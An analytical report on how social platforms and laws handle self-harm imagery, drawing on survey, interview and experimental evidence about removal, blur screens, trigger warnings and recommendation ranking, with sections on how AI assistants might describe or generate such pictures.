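Like Meta, X (formerly Twitter) now forbids more than it once did, but its rules differ from Meta's. The older version of Twitter's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* defined the offence as promotion or encouragement, and gave examples of phrases that recommend a method or urge someone on. X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* (March 2026) also bars material that depicts self-harm without a recovery context, but explicitly allows people to disclose ongoing self-harm.

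TikTok's rule is the shortest. The summary that took effect in September 2025 bars content that "shows, promotes, or provides instructions for" suicide or self-harm, as reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. In April 2026, TikTok told California's attorney general that its guidelines had not changed since its previous report (*California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report*, 2026). On an older safety page, *Suicide & self-harm*, TikTok also says it supports people who share personal experiences "in a safe way".

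| | Graphic picture of self-harm | Healed scars | Disclosure in words | Drawings and fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Bans in any context | Covers and limits to adults when the post is about self-injury, suicide or recovery | Allows for adults and offers help | Bans if graphic or encouraging |
| TikTok | Bans content that "shows" self-harm | No separate rule in the summary | Supports "safe" sharing of experience | No separate rule in the summary |
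| YouTube | Bans, but may accept if sufficiently blurred | No separate rule | Allows, with limits on detail | Weighs artistic or dramatic context |
| X | Bans without a recovery context | Allows in a recovery context if not graphic | Allows and offers help | No separate rule |

All four platforms ban encouragement of self-harm and instructions for it. They differ most on whether an explanation can make a picture acceptable. Meta bans graphic pictures even when they come with an explanation. X takes the explanation into account, but its policy is unclear about a graphic photograph with a sincere caption about recovery. The policy doesn't clearly ban the photograph as a depiction, yet its list of acceptable media mentions only scars that are not graphic. YouTube has the most flexible rules, because its reviewers can allow a video, restrict it by age, remove it or add a panel of crisis resources.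 A first violation on YouTube usually brings a warning, which the user can clear by taking a short training course and then following the rule for 90 days.

X also forbids telling people that their wounds are not severe enough. None of the 2012 rules mentioned this, although comparing injuries is one of the harms that viewers describe most consistently. This rule is about how people treat one another, and a moderator would have to read the comments to enforce it.

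### What the law requires

Most of these rules began as voluntary policies, but in Britain the Online Safety Act 2023 made some of them a legal duty. The Act's most serious category of legal material harmful to children includes pornography and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for deliberate self-injury. A service that children are likely to use must have proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering this material. Ofcom's children's codes, which set out how services can comply, took effect in July 2025. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

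The Act also gives platforms a reason to ban such content for everyone. A service that permits it for adults must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. A service whose terms forbid it for all users is exempt from that requirement but still has a duty to protect children.

The legal test is close to the one platforms used in 2012. It covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-harm, whether or not the content is graphic. Ofcom reads the test broadly enough to include some pictures of wounds without appropriate context, but the Act leaves Meta to decide whether other adults can see an adult's graphic admission of self-harm. For adults, the duty to remove content applies only to illegal content, such as posts that intentionally encourage serious self-harm. Since the government made such encouragement a priority offence, platforms have had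 to take steps to prevent people from encountering these posts, as well as remove those they learn about.

The European Union's Digital Services Act contains no list of forbidden self-harm content. Other European and national laws determine what is illegal. Platforms open to children must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess, at least once a year, the risks they pose to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and must reduce those risks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. A company could meet these duties by removing a type of post, covering it or recommending it less, if this dealt with the risk.

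European law also requires platforms that remove a post to tell the person who posted it why, and all but small companies must let that person challenge the decision. The same rules apply when a platform leaves a post up but deliberately makes it less visible. Someone whose picture of healed scars no longer appears in search results should therefore receive an explanation. Without one, they might never notice the change.

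### Too much left up, or too much taken down

Campaigners wanted a law because they did not trust companies to keep promises made under pressure. Stefani, Galera and Tanase recount in *Instagram bans graphic self-harm images* that in 2019 Anne Longfield, then Children's Commissioner for England, called for a statutory duty of care towards young users. They also describe a rival proposal to prosecute users who share graphic material, much as the law treats people who share intimate images without consent, but object that this would leave the companies unaccountable. Prosecuting users would have had a worse effect on admission posts, because the person committing the offence would often have been the person in the photograph.

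One can argue that platforms still leave too much up, partly because of how they enforce their rules, which was Ian Russell's worry in October 2019, and partly because of the rules themselves. Meta still lets adults see written admissions, vague suicidal statements and healed scars, but turning 18 does not make anyone less vulnerable. Methods can also spread through text, which a rule focused on graphic pictures will miss.

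Clinicians and researchers who oppose blanket bans mostly accept the ban on graphic photographs but object to going much further. The experts Instagram consulted in 2019 recommended the ban, but also said that sharing experiences of self-harm often connects people with support that can save lives. Samaritans said it wanted to work with platforms to "maximise supportive content and minimise harmful content". Arendt did not rule out a similar benefit from less graphic posts.

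The disagreement is therefore limited to scars, drawings and words. It depends on how many vulnerable viewers such posts harm and how many people would lose a route to help without them, and neither side has good figures for these numbers. When the evidence is this weak, covering a post or recommending it less has an advantage over removing it, because people can still reach the post if the platform turns out to be wrong.

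Another objection is that people can choose not to post a drawing, but scars on their arms show in ordinary summer photographs. Happiful quoted an Instagram user who posted a picture despite expecting the company to censor it, and who complained that the new rules labelled people "based on their skin".

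## What removal does to the people whose posts are taken down

The case against stricter rules largely concerns the people who break them, often without meaning to. Most of the evidence on how removal affects these people comes from their own accounts. The largest set of figures is from the British survey by Marchant and colleagues, in which nearly all respondents had a history of self-harm.

### What posters said about losing a post

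Marchant and colleagues asked respondents whether a platform had ever censored or removed one of their own posts, and whether this had been helpful or harmful at the time. They asked separately about three kinds of post.

| Kind of post | Had one censored or removed | Extremely harmful | Harmful | Neither | Helpful or extremely helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12.2% (609 people) | 22.6% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 8.5% |
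| Visible healed scars | 21.1% (1,047) | 58.3% | 31.3% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21.1% (1,044) | 51.1% | 35.8% | 10.6% | 2.5% |

Adding the two columns for harm shows that 59% of people who lost a self-harm post felt that the removal harmed them, compared with 90% for posts with healed scars and 87% for posts about recovery or awareness. The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 90% for everyone who lost a post over mental health or self-harm content, which is wrong for the self-harm posts. A third of the people who lost a self-harm post felt that the removal made no difference, and about one in twelve thought it had helped.

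So people minded least when a platform acted against the posts its rules most clearly forbid. Someone who posts a picture of an injury may half expect to lose it, whereas someone who posts a holiday photograph has no reason to think they have broken a rule. This explanation is a guess, since the survey had no question about what people expected.

The question covered censoring as well as removal, so for some respondents a picture had only been blurred. Respondents also classified their own posts, and a moderator might have disagreed about whether a scar had healed. The biggest weakness is that nobody asked respondents what they meant by "harmful", which could mean an evening's anger or a return to self-harm.

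Half of the people who had a self-harm post removed lost it within a day, but 24 of them had one removed more than a year after posting it. By then, most of the post's eventual viewers had probably seen it, so removal protected few people, and the person who wrote it had had a year to grow attached to it.

### A record, a community and an explanation

Interviews give a better idea of what the harm is. *Experiences of moderation, moderators, and moderating by online users* (Haime, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 14 people who had engaged with self-harm or suicide content online. Some were interviewed again three and six months later and kept diaries in between. One participant used Instagram to keep a private record of their self-harm in pictures. Instagram sometimes took a picture down without warning but left similar ones up. The notice mentioned only a violation,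 and the participant could no longer recall what they had written. They had kept the record to remember how they had felt.

People with eating disorders describe the same loss. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020), Feuston, Taylor and Piper interviewed 20 adults whose content had been removed. Two of them compared their posts to a diary. One had reread old entries during recovery and could see that her obsessive thoughts were becoming rarer. Most of the 20 did not usually save copies elsewhere, so they lost the material completely.

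In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 85% of respondents wanted to be able to keep a post for themselves while the platform hid it from everyone else. This would protect other viewers as well as deletion does. It carries some risk for the person who keeps the post, because pictures of injuries can bring back memories of self-harm and strengthen the urge, and a private album might do so for years. The risk seems smaller for written posts, and it hardly applies to photographs removed because they show old scars.

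Shame comes up repeatedly, even where the moderators meant well. A participant in Haime and colleagues' study posted a short expression of despair on a forum. The moderators removed it and sent details of where to find support, but the participant felt almost like a criminal, or at least as if they had done something badly wrong, and was surprised that worse posts had stayed up. A woman interviewed by Feuston and colleagues had posted a photograph of herself while she was trying to regain weight, and Instagram removed it because she looked too thin. She said she felt "unworthy to be seen".

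Suspending an account takes away much more than a single post, since the user may lose years of posts and the only means of reaching friends whose real names they never knew. Eleven percent of Marchant and colleagues' respondents had had an account suspended for breaking rules on self-harm content, and 76% of those called the suspension harmful or extremely harmful. Only 34% had received a clear explanation. Feuston and colleagues interviewed a young woman whose blog Tumblr had closed. Tumblr never answered when she asked for an explanation and tried to recover the blog. She later joined other communities but mostly read without writing, because she feared that someone would find a reason to make her "disappear".

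When platforms don't explain their decisions, people guess at the reasons. A blogger in Haime and colleagues' study could not publish one or two posts and supposed the site had a list of forbidden words. The volunteers who run support groups sometimes do better. One participant who helped moderate a community said they would delete a damaging comment and then write to the person to explain why. Another had nearly left the group after a stern first warning, and tried to be gentler as a moderator.

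### Do people go quiet?

A more serious charge is that removal teaches people to stop talking about self-harm, and therefore to stop asking for help. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 79% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated, but this was an opinion about other people. Only about one in ten said the 2019 changes had affected what they themselves posted.

Comparing posts from before and after a ban avoids relying on people's memories. For *Analyzing tweets before and after Meta’s graphic self-harm imagery ban* (2025), Moghimi, Keller and colleagues randomly sampled tweets from each week between October 2018 and May 2019, roughly 16 weeks either side of the ban on 7 February. The tweets all contained "self-harm" or one of two clinical terms. Two people coded each of the 3,846 tweets that remained after exclusions.

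| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts of self-harm or suicide | 592 | 377 |
| Giving or receiving support | 298 | 216 |
| Asking for advice | 28 | 92 |
| Trying to understand self-harm | 463 | 1,118 |
| Favourable to self-harm | 52 | 55 |

The rows overlap because the coders sorted each tweet by type, theme and attitude. The first two rows seem to show people falling silent, and Moghimi and colleagues suggest that users may have become more guarded as norms changed across platforms. But requests for advice more than tripled, and one would expect them to fall if people had become afraid to ask for help.

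The sampling makes even the fall in personal accounts hard to interpret. The researchers drew the same number of tweets each week, so their counts are shares of the sample. If the ban and the news coverage of it prompted a lot of general discussion, personal accounts would have become a smaller share even if people were writing as many as ever. The large rise in tweets about understanding self-harm suggests that something like this happened. The ban also applied to Instagram and Facebook, not Twitter, and the study had no comparison group. Searching for "self-harm" also brought in unrelated tweets: about one in twelve concerned Brexit, which many people were calling an act of national self-harm.

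In *Ephemerality as Stigma in Algorithmic Contexts*, Vera and Mohammadi (2026) analysed 973 TikTok videos about self-injury without suicidal intent. Videos were more likely to become unavailable if they showed scars, carried a trigger warning or described self-injury in the language of addiction. The measure counts videos that users deleted as well as those that TikTok removed, so it does not show how much of the loss was due to moderation. Either explanation is discouraging in the case of trigger warnings, because it means that people who warned viewers were more likely to have their videos removed or to decide to delete them.

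### Whether posting helps the person who posts

How much damage removal does depends partly on whether posting about self-harm was helping or harming the person. Robinson and colleagues' Australian survey included 145 people who had posted or created content about self-harm or suicide. About a third (33.8%) said that doing so was helpful, and 22.1% said it was harmful. It stopped 32.4% from self-harming, by their own account, and increased the desire to self-harm in 26.2%. For suicidal feelings, 25.5% reported that posting stopped them and 26.2% that it increased them.

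The gap between 32.4% and 26.2% is nine people, which could easily be chance. Robinson and colleagues conclude that active posting or help-seeking appears to be helpful, but their figures on posting are more mixed. Since they asked about each effect separately, the same person may have reported relief from one post and a stronger urge after another. They did not separate photographs from text, so their figures do not show whether posting the pictures that platforms remove is worse for people than posting the text that platforms allow.

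People's reasons for seeking support online help explain the loss. Among the 267 Australians who had sought support on social media for self-harm or suicide, 45% said it was free and easy to find, 43% did not want to worry or burden family and friends, and 34% had nobody to talk to in person. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm*, reports that poor treatment and stigma in conventional services had driven users of online peer support to look for alternatives. For them, having a post removed can feel like another rejection.

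Anna Lavis and Rachel Winter make the fullest case for this kind of support. When Instagram announced its ban in February 2019, their *Self-harm and social media* warned that a "knee-jerk" ban could harm young people. They studied posts on Twitter, Reddit and Instagram from 2018 and 2019, as well as interviews about people's use of self-harm content. The National Elf Service, a website that appraises mental health research, describes widespread support in those posts for resisting self-harm, with people celebrating even small achievements. In *Online self-harm content might provide peer support to young people*, a digest from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, Lavis says that "moves to eradicate self-harm content risk being harmful".

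Instagram's February ban covered graphic pictures but not written conversation, and most of what Lavis and Winter value could survive without the pictures. Their warning applies more strongly to later removals, when platforms also took down posts showing scars and posts about recovery.

Peer support does not always help people either. According to *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm*, poorly moderated groups can make self-harm seem normal or glamorous, and can draw attention away from recovery through unhealthy comparison. *Investigating the Impact of Lived Experience Stories on Self-Harm* notes, citing earlier research, that even material intended to discourage self-harm may reinforce it in these ways. Losing such a community would hurt at first but might be a good thing a year later, and a question about how removal felt "at the time" would miss any later benefit.

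### Weighing posters against viewers

The people who post self-harm content are largely the same people who view it, so they are not two groups with opposing interests. Most of Marchant and colleagues' respondents said seeing self-harm content had made their own self-harm more severe. Half thought the 2019 restrictions had made social media safer, and more moderation was among the changes respondents most often said would help.

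Haime and colleagues' participants also wanted moderation, and several preferred a Facebook group because its volunteers watched it so closely. Two of these participants were volunteers there themselves, so they were not neutral. One of the two also provides the study's clearest example of harm to a viewer. While moderating the group, they came across a post about a way of self-harming that was new to them, and later tried it themselves. Removing the post protected the other members but not the moderator. A companion paper, *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content*, reports that five of the 14 participants recalled self-harm or suicidal behaviour as a result of engaging with online content.

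Removing a post hurts one person, and perhaps a few friends who were talking to them, while leaving it up may expose thousands. If a graphic photograph led even one viewer in a thousand to self-harm, that would outweigh a good deal of embarrassment for the poster, but it would less clearly outweigh the loss of a community that was keeping someone alive. Nobody knows how often either happens, and the survey answers cannot settle the question because they measure self-harm among viewers but only a general sense of harm among posters.

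The people who might complain most are also missing from the research. None of Marchant and colleagues' 17 interviewees had lost a post, and Haime and colleagues could not recruit anyone who publicly posted the most harmful material. Those who do answer surveys about moderation may be the ones with a grievance. A comparison between people who lost a post and similar people who kept one would help most. A platform could make this comparison by following up users whose posts scored just above or just below the threshold at which its software removes posts.

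The existing figures support removing some kinds of post more than others. Viewers most often blame graphic photographs, and posters mind losing self-harm content less than anything else in the survey, so there is still a case for removing these photographs. The case is much weaker for recovery posts and posts showing scars, because posters report more harm from their removal and there is less evidence that viewers need protecting.

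A good part of the damage also comes from how platforms remove posts. Platforms could give a reason, let the person keep a copy and avoid closing the account. None of this would leave more graphic pictures in public view. Australians who had seen self-harm or suicide content seem to draw a similar distinction. Asked which safety measures they supported, 46% chose removing or censoring images of self-harm or suicide, but only 25% chose restricting accounts that repeatedly post about it.

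### Why healed scars are the hardest case

Scars show in ordinary photographs, so people who have them could be sure of complying with a rule against showing scars only by staying out of their own pictures. In the focus groups that Marchant and colleagues ran before their survey, people described school prom pictures that a platform had marked with a warning because scars were visible. A participant in Haime and colleagues' study objected that platforms seemed to take down any picture with scars, even though some people see theirs as a sign of recovery and part of who they are.

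This probably explains why posters rate these removals as the most harmful. A platform that takes down an encouraging caption is objecting to something the person did, but someone whose swimming photograph is taken down is likely to conclude that the platform objects to their body. A later apology would not necessarily undo that.

Instagram's 2019 rules allowed healed scars, yet a fifth of the respondents in 2022 said they had a post censored or removed because of them. Some of these cases may predate the rules or come from other platforms, and in some the post was probably covered rather than removed, which the rules permitted. Others must have been mistakes or disagreements about what counts as healed. Healing is gradual, so any rule that treats wounds and scars differently has to set a cutoff, and a moderator has only one photograph to judge by.

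Protecting viewers still matters here, because scars can invite comparison, even though viewers in earlier studies described pictures of fading scars as helpful. In Screenshot's *TikTok users are using secret hashtags to discuss self harm*, a young woman who makes videos about her own experience says that seeing someone with worse scars makes hers feel less serious, though she doesn't blame the people who post them. This is one person's account in a magazine, and much weaker evidence than viewers' complaints about fresh injuries.

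A rule based on the picture alone will therefore get many of these cases wrong. The same scars can appear in a family snapshot, in a post marking two years of recovery, and in a post inviting others to compare scars. A platform has good reason to remove only the last, because of the invitation. If the poster doesn't mention self-harm in the caption, it is fairest to leave the photograph up, since removal could harm the poster a great deal and any benefit to viewers is speculative.

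### When there is no audience

Platforms weigh the distress that removing a post causes the poster against the benefit to other viewers. A private conversation with an assistant has no other viewers, but being turned away after disclosing self-harm is still distressing and could be as shaming as it is in public, although none of these researchers studied assistants.

The participant who kept a picture diary on Instagram comes closest to this situation. If the account was as private as they described, removing its pictures protected very few people, perhaps only the participant. The narrower question is then whether keeping and revisiting such pictures is good for the person in them. The Australian figures on posting suggest that this varies from person to person, but they also include the effects of other people's comments, which a private conversation would not have.

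Some rules don't depend on a public audience. Instructions for self-harm can endanger even a single reader, so the reason for withholding them is as strong in private as on a public feed.

Losing the audience also means losing the company of other people. Of the Australians who sought support on social media, 41% wanted to connect with people who had been through something similar, and an assistant has no such experience to share. It might still suit those who wanted something free and easy to reach, or who were afraid of burdening their families.

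## Blurring and content warnings

A platform may cover a picture instead of removing it so that viewers can avoid it or prepare themselves before looking. In experiments, most people have uncovered the picture, and warnings have not made it less upsetting.

### From a flag to a tap

Instagram introduced its sensitivity screens in 2017. Hunter-Hart explained in *Instagram's 'Sensitive Content' Filters Are Trigger Warnings* that when a user reported a picture, a review team decided whether to cover it, and anyone who wanted to see it anyway could tap to reveal it.

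In the two eating disorder cases that the Oversight Board decided in November 2025, Meta's automated systems flagged the posts and human reviewers then judged them. One reviewer could see only the third picture in a series, and mistook advice about not commenting on people's weight for encouragement of eating disorders. These reviewers were deciding whether to remove posts, but covering a post with a blur or warning requires the same sort of judgement. Someone has to decide whether an injury has healed, whether the picture is graphic and whether the post is about self-harm.

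The viewer then sees a blur, a short warning and a button. According to Meta's *Providing context on sensitive or misleading content*, the screen is there "to inform people about the content before they view it", but in practice it gives them very little information. *A nervous wait* (2023), which reports three experiments on the screens, quotes two versions of Instagram's warning. One mentions content that people may find "offensive or disturbing", and the other mentions "graphic or violent content". Either could refer to a car crash, a war or an injury, and the second doesn't describe a healed scar, which is neither graphic nor violent.

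In *Tightening Our Policies and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm* (2019), Meta gave a different reason for covering images of healed self-harm cuts, which was to avoid "unintentionally promoting self-harm". Covering the images can help with this only if it stops some people from looking at them.

### Most people look

Much of the research on these screens comes from psychologists at Flinders University in Australia. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2023) found that about 80% of participants in one study said they would uncover a picture, and about 85% in another did. People with more severe symptoms of depression and other conditions were no more likely to leave the picture covered.

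To test whether curiosity wears off after one picture, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, mixed a series of covered pictures with pleasant and neutral ones. Many people kept uncovering them, and again symptoms made no difference. In *A nervous wait*, 263 American adults from this research came across 20 covered pictures on average in five minutes and uncovered 71% of them. Just over half uncovered every one, and about 5% uncovered none. These figures exclude 34 people who said they had uncovered pictures because they thought the task required it.

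People behave similarly outside the laboratory. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly half saw at least one trigger warning, a notice that material may upset people, especially those with past trauma. Of those, about 11% always avoided the material and more than a third always looked. The most common reason for looking was curiosity. *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) reports that nearly 90% chose to view the content, but that figure seems to include everyone who looked even once. The 11% who always avoided it are at most about 14 people, too few to show what sort of person heeds a warning.

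If people uncover 71% of covered pictures, covers still hide the other 29%, which people would have seen in a feed without covers. That may matter a great deal to a person who is trying to avoid pictures of self-harm, even if most people with the same symptoms would look. But the person has to decide whether to look when the picture appears, and may decide differently on a bad night.

### Whether a warning prepares people

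*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings*, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, combined the results of 12 studies. In the table, the number of studies behind each result comes from *Caution*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the published paper. The effect sizes come from a summary of a 2022 preprint by Life in Mind, an Australian suicide prevention website. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

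| Effect of a warning on | Studies | Effect size (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 (-0.05 to 0.10) |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 (-0.09 to 0.21) |

Warnings made people more anxious while they waited for the content and hardly changed how they felt afterwards. The National Elf Service points out that the studies tested mainly Western adults and usually measured their reactions straight away, in a single session. The results are therefore weak evidence of how warnings affect teenagers, or people who see them every day for months.

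*A nervous wait* reached much the same conclusion about Instagram's covers. In one experiment, 203 people looked through a mock feed. Half saw a feed with 20 covers they could not remove, and the other half saw plain grey squares instead. Anxiety rose slightly in the first group but not in the second, so the cover is itself a little unpleasant.

In another experiment, 220 people saw 20 unpleasant photographs, and half of the participants saw a cover for five seconds before each one. Anxiety rose about equally in both groups. The researchers calculated that the results were about six times as likely if the covers made no difference as if they made anxiety worse. They call this strong evidence, although it ranks one grade lower under the guidelines they cite.

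The photographs came from a standard research collection and were not chosen to show self-harm. The experiments also measured anxiety and mood but not urges to self-harm, which matter more for the people these covers are meant to protect.

### What people who self-harm say they would do

In the British survey by Marchant and colleagues, almost all respondents had seen a covered post, and 73% had seen one on a page of recommendations. When shown an example with a generic warning, 91% said they would be likely or very likely to open such a post, and 3% said unlikely or very unlikely.

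The researchers then asked whether a warning that specifically mentioned self-harm would make a difference. Of those asked, 36% said it would make them more likely to open the post, 35% said less likely, and 29% said it would make no difference.

The paper's abstract compares answers to two different questions, which makes the specific warning sound far more effective. It reports that 64% would be "very likely" to click on a post with a generic warning but only 15% on one with a self-harm warning. In the full results, the 15% are people who said the self-harm warning would make them "much more likely" to click.

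A specific label may therefore keep about a third of these people away and draw in another third. The survey doesn't show which group was at greater risk. The same label would help someone who is recovering avoid the pictures and help someone who wants to compare them with their own injuries find them.

Interviews by the same team suggest that covers also become less effective when platforms use them too freely. One interviewee scrolled past material that might set them back. Another liked being able to choose, but had sometimes opened a post and wondered why anyone had censored it. People who keep finding harmless pictures behind covers have little reason to take the next one seriously.

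Of those surveyed, 89% thought that covering a post or adding a warning could draw more attention to the poster. This is a particular problem for someone whose healed scars happen to show in a picture, because the cover makes everyone aware that there is something to look for.

Even so, content warnings were among the safety features that respondents endorsed most often in the Australian survey by Robinson and colleagues. Young people and those with experience of self-harm or suicidal thoughts found them more helpful than others did. This is consistent with the experiments, since people can value having a choice and still usually choose to look.

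### Warnings that might work better

If people uncover blurred pictures mainly to find out what they show, describing the content should reduce the temptation. Simister (2024) tested this in *Beyond the blur* by varying how much the warning screen revealed. Participants uncovered pictures most often when the screen, like Instagram's, gave no information about the content, and least often when it described the picture.

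The description has to be short. In the first of two experiments in *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025), detailed descriptions caused more anxiety than an ordinary screen, but brief ones did not. In the second, a brief description made people less likely to uncover the picture, though most still did.

A vague warning may also do harm. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, reports a trial in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of violence and a fatal accident. Over the next three days, people who had seen a vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had seen a detailed one. But people who had seen only an age restriction did not have this increase either, so the trial is stronger evidence against vague warnings than for detailed ones.

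For self-harm, this evidence suggests that a label should describe the picture in a few plain words, such as "healed self-harm scars", rather than call it "sensitive content". The British survey is a reason for caution, because the people most drawn to such pictures may respond differently from the general public. A platform could test the descriptive label on a random half of covered posts and compare how many people open the posts in each half.

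A screen could also suggest what to do after looking. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), researchers taught participants to distract themselves or to think about a picture in a less upsetting way. Participants reported less distress when the screen reminded them to use one of these techniques, and a second study found a similar benefit from distraction. But Bridgland told Dolan in October 2025 that attempts to improve warnings had not succeeded, and that she was looking for ways to help people after they had seen something upsetting. The new result is encouraging, but such instructions are easier to follow in a study than alone at night with an urge to self-harm.

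Filters that users set in advance spare them from deciding in the moment. Meta's *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* (2021) describes an Instagram setting with three levels, the loosest of which was unavailable to under-18s. The setting covers several kinds of sensitive content, so it doesn't help someone who wants to follow war reporting but avoid self-harm content. One of Marchant and colleagues' interviewees proposed that people choose from a list of warnings when they post, so that others could block any post with a particular warning. In the survey, 88% of respondents wanted more control over what they saw. A filter like this would let people decide when they feel well what they will see when they feel worse, though it would miss posts with the wrong warning or none.

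Several interviewees preferred blocking self-harm content completely for children to blurring it, since a child can tap a blur away. The experiments support this preference, because a cover that most adults remove is unlikely to stop a curious 12-year-old. Meta decided in 2024 to hide self-harm posts from teenagers, but this works only if the company knows which users are children. In the British survey, 69% of respondents had first seen self-harm content on social media between the ages of 11 and 14, and another 17% at 10 or younger. One interviewee had joined Instagram at 11, below its minimum age.

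### Describing a picture to someone who cannot see it

An assistant faces a version of the same problem whenever it describes a picture in words. Suppose a blind woman asks what is in a photograph a friend sent her, and it shows injuries that may be self-inflicted. If the assistant refuses to describe it, she knows less than a sighted person would and cannot tell whether her friend needs help. The refusal works like the covers that people could not remove, which made them anxious and gave them no information.

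Describing everything at once would also be a mistake, because a blind person listening to a description may hear the worst of it before deciding to stop, whereas a sighted person can look away. The trials of brief and detailed labels suggest giving a short answer first, such as "The photo shows someone's arm with injuries that look recent and may be self-inflicted," and then offering to say more. The short answer serves as a specific content label, and the user can ask for more detail much as she would tap to reveal a blurred image.

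How much more she needs depends on why she is asking. If she is worried about her friend, she needs to know whether the injuries look urgent, whether the picture contains writing and whether anything in it suggests where the friend is. If the injury is her own and she wants to know how it is healing, she needs to know about the signs a sighted person would check for, such as redness or swelling. Counting the wounds or describing how someone made them would rarely help in either case, and could invite comparison or imitation. If something dangerous is still within the friend's reach, the assistant should tell her so without explaining how to use it.

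Scars in an ordinary photograph call for less intervention. If a user asks who is in a wedding picture, the assistant should name or describe the people, and a cousin's scarred arm is irrelevant. But if the user asks for a full description or about the scars, the assistant should answer truthfully. Always leaving the scars out would hide something that everyone else at the wedding could see.

OpenAI's published rules are compatible with this approach. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* summarises an early-2025 version of the company's rules for model behaviour. Those rules barred models from encouraging self-harm, but allowed gore in appropriate contexts and let models transform sensitive material that a user had supplied. Describing a user's own photograph is close to transforming it, so the rules seem to permit a plain description. The April version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also states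 an aim to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe. It calls for extra care with teenagers, which is a reason to keep the first description short but not to withhold it.

Sighted people could use descriptions in the same way. A father who receives a worrying picture from his daughter's school may want to know what it shows before he opens it, and an assistant's description can give him more information than a blur. The description may also upset him less than the picture. People interviewed for *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) generally found text with a warning less distressing than pictures or video, although text can still upset people badly.

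### Finding, editing and creating pictures

A platform covers a photograph partly because it cannot change what the photograph shows, but an assistant that creates pictures can make one that isn't graphic. It can draw two friends talking on a bench for a charity's leaflet about self-harm, or give someone marking a year of recovery a picture of themselves with faded scars. Very few people need a realistic picture of a fresh wound, and a medical teacher who does can get one from a clinical image library.

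OpenAI prohibits using its services to promote suicide or self-harm (*Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025). Within that limit, the company has tried to refuse less. When ChatGPT gained a new image generator, OpenAI moved away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing real-world harm, according to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by a member of its staff.

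OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes three checks. One classifier examines the written request, another examines any picture the user supplies, and a final check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) says the newer model builds on the same safeguards and adds others.

The final check, on the generated picture, is useful for self-harm because an innocent-sounding request can still produce a graphic one. Checking the pictures users upload is riskier. If the classifier treated healed scars as self-harm content, it could stop someone from brightening their own beach photograph, and they would probably react much as people do when Instagram removes such pictures.

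Editing also raises a question of consent. If someone asks the assistant to remove the scars from their own photograph, that is their choice and needs no comment. If they ask only for better lighting, the scars should stay, because smoothing them away unasked would suggest that they were a flaw. A request to add realistic injuries to a photograph of a real person needs a much better reason than curiosity, because the result could frighten that person's family or be used to mock them.

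An assistant can also search for pictures that already exist. It is reasonable to ask how scars fade over the years, and a written explanation or a medical website can usually answer the question well. If a picture would help, the assistant can choose one of healed scars and say what it shows before displaying it. But when someone searches their own photo library for last summer's holiday, the results should include the pictures that show their scars.

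## Keeping self-harm content out of recommendations

Keeping self-harm pictures out of recommendations keeps them away from people who have not asked for them, whereas a cover lets people choose whether to view a picture that has already reached their screen. In the British survey by Marchant and colleagues, 82.9% of respondents had seen self-harm content that they did not search for. Nearly all of them had a history of self-harm, so the figure is probably lower among users in general. Some of the posts may also have come from friends or accounts they followed rather than from recommendations. In the same survey, 43% said they always or often came across such content by accident, and 28% said they often or mostly did so on purpose.

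### How lingering changes a feed

To rank a person's feed by predicted engagement, a platform gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. Its software estimates how likely the person is to watch, like, save or share each post, combines the estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then records what the person does and uses that to make its next estimates.

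Platforms can record very small actions. Varney (2022), the solicitor for one girl's family, says in *A family's battle against the tech giants* that Pinterest's data showed when the girl had merely paused on a picture. But people pause because they are horrified or worried about a friend, as well as because they want more, and the length of a pause doesn't show the reason for it.

Suppose a woman's feed has room for two videos, and the software scores each video by the number of seconds it predicts she will watch.

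| Video | At first | After she lingers | After she lingers, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Recipe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Self-harm video | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Recovery story | 5 | 11 | 2.2 |

At first the software recommends a football video and a recipe video to a user. Then a friend sends her a self-harm video, and she watches it for most of a minute. The software raises its estimate of how long she will watch similar videos from 6 seconds to 15, so it now recommends one of them first and drops the recipe. If she watches that one too, the estimate will rise again.

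A penalty that multiplies the score by 0.2 brings the self-harm video down to 3, and she gets the football and the recipe again. But if she keeps finding such videos elsewhere and watching them, her predicted watch time may rise to 70 seconds. The video's penalised score is then 14, enough to put it back on top. The penalty thus protects a casual viewer better than someone who watches intently, who may be in more danger. Making the video ineligible for recommendation avoids this problem because the video is never ranked, however long she is predicted to watch it. Neither measure works on a video that the platform has failed to recognise as self-harm content.

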